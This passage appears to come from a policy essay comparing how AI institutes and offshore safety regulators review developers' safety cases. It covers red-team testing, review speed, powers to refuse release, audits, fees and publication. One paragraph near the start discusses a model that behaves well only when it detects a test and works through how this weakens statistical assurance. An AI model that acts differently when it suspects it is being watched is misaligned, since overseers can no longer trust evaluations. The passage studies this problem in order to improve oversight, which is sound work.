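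These tests are most convincing when the model fails. If a red team obtains a weapon recipe, the safeguard does not work, whatever the developer argued. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Inspectors of physical equipment such as ventilation dampers do not have this problem. The Star reports that UK AISI is studying whether models detect tests and change their behaviour.

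Suppose a reviewer runs 1,000 such tests and sees no misconduct. Normally this would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model misbehaves in no more than about 0.3 per cent of similar situations. But suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 40 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 7 per cent. This is the worst case, since a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. The reviewer cannot easily tell how much the model's suspicion affected the result.

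Testing a model also reveals little about how the company operates, such as where Anthropic had failed to run its biological weapon filters. An AI institute is at a disadvantage here compared with an offshore inspector, who can walk round the platform and ask a technician to explain the equipment.

AI systems also change much faster than production platforms. A platform with a 25-year life might need six safety case submissions in all, while a developer may replace its best model within months. A slow review may therefore describe a system the developer has already replaced. METR published its report nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and expected the risk it had measured to grow substantially over the following months. METR's answer is to assess each company at regular intervals instead of each model at its release. The EU code requires developers to update the reports on their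 most capable models at least every six months. Both approaches are closer to periodic inspection than to a single acceptance that lasts for the life of an installation.

Each of these reviews takes longer because good practice isn't settled. On 24 November 2026, NIST was still asking for public comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its draft on how to measure the extra help that AI gives people with dangerous tasks. Developers have relied on such measurements for years to argue that their models are safe to release. Until reviewers and developers agree on how to make these measurements, a reviewer has to argue about the method as well as the result.

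AI institutes differ most from offshore regulators in their power to refuse. Offshore operators knew that a platform had to stop operating if the regulator did not accept its safety case. The British and American institutes cannot make this threat, and the EU's power to refuse applies after release, when withdrawing a model would disrupt everyone already using it. An institute can still embarrass a developer by publishing its findings, but this works best against companies that care about their reputation for safety, which are probably not the ones that most need a regulator.

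### Proposals and objections

A legal right of access would stop developers from choosing what to show a reviewer. In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by government. In its letter, published by member group ARI (2026), the coalition argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. The usual objection is that developers would be less candid and answer through lawyers if compelled, and METR's weeks inside Anthropic give this some support. But British inspectors have long had legal powers and still get most of their information by asking. A legal right would also protect reviewers' access when they publish findings a developer dislikes.

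Britain faces a further difficulty because most of the leading developers are American. A developer that disliked a British demand could release its model elsewhere first. Doing this to the EU is less attractive because its market is larger. A modest British law might require developers to give UK AISI the same documents they already send to the EU, which would add little work for them.

Fees from AI companies could pay for the reviewers. At HSE's hourly rate, a review as long as that of DeepMind's case would cost about £200,000, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing. Under a separate law, the EU already charges the largest online platforms for supervising them. One objection is that an institute whose budget comes from five companies may hesitate to shut one of them down. A government can reduce this risk by setting the fee in law and collecting it whatever the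 reviewer decides. A stronger objection is that fees will not solve the recruitment problem if public pay rules stop the institute from spending them on salaries.

Accredited private auditors could avoid those pay rules. Buhl and colleagues wanted governments to help fund outside reviewers, and the White House accord already calls for external auditors. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the administration may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. If developers write the standards, then choose and pay the auditors who apply them, they could pick the least demanding auditors. QinetiQ signed for reports it had not read, even though it had experts and a formal role. Private auditors would be more useful if a government body assigned them, set the scope of each audit and reassessed a few randomly chosen cases.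 That body would need enough expertise of its own to notice a bad audit, so auditors can supplement an institute's work but cannot replace the institute.

Publishing safety cases would let anyone look for flaws, as Barrett and colleagues did in DeepMind's. Developers object that full publication would reveal trade secrets and show attackers which safeguards are weak, and they are right about some details, such as how a filter recognises a dangerous request. Publication may also encourage developers to write for the press instead of the reviewer. The EU code tries to avoid both problems by requiring developers to send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where it would help to assess or reduce the risk. Because developers write these summaries themselves, the office could instead publish its own review of each report and state, as SecureBio does, whether anything omitted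 from the review affects the conclusion.
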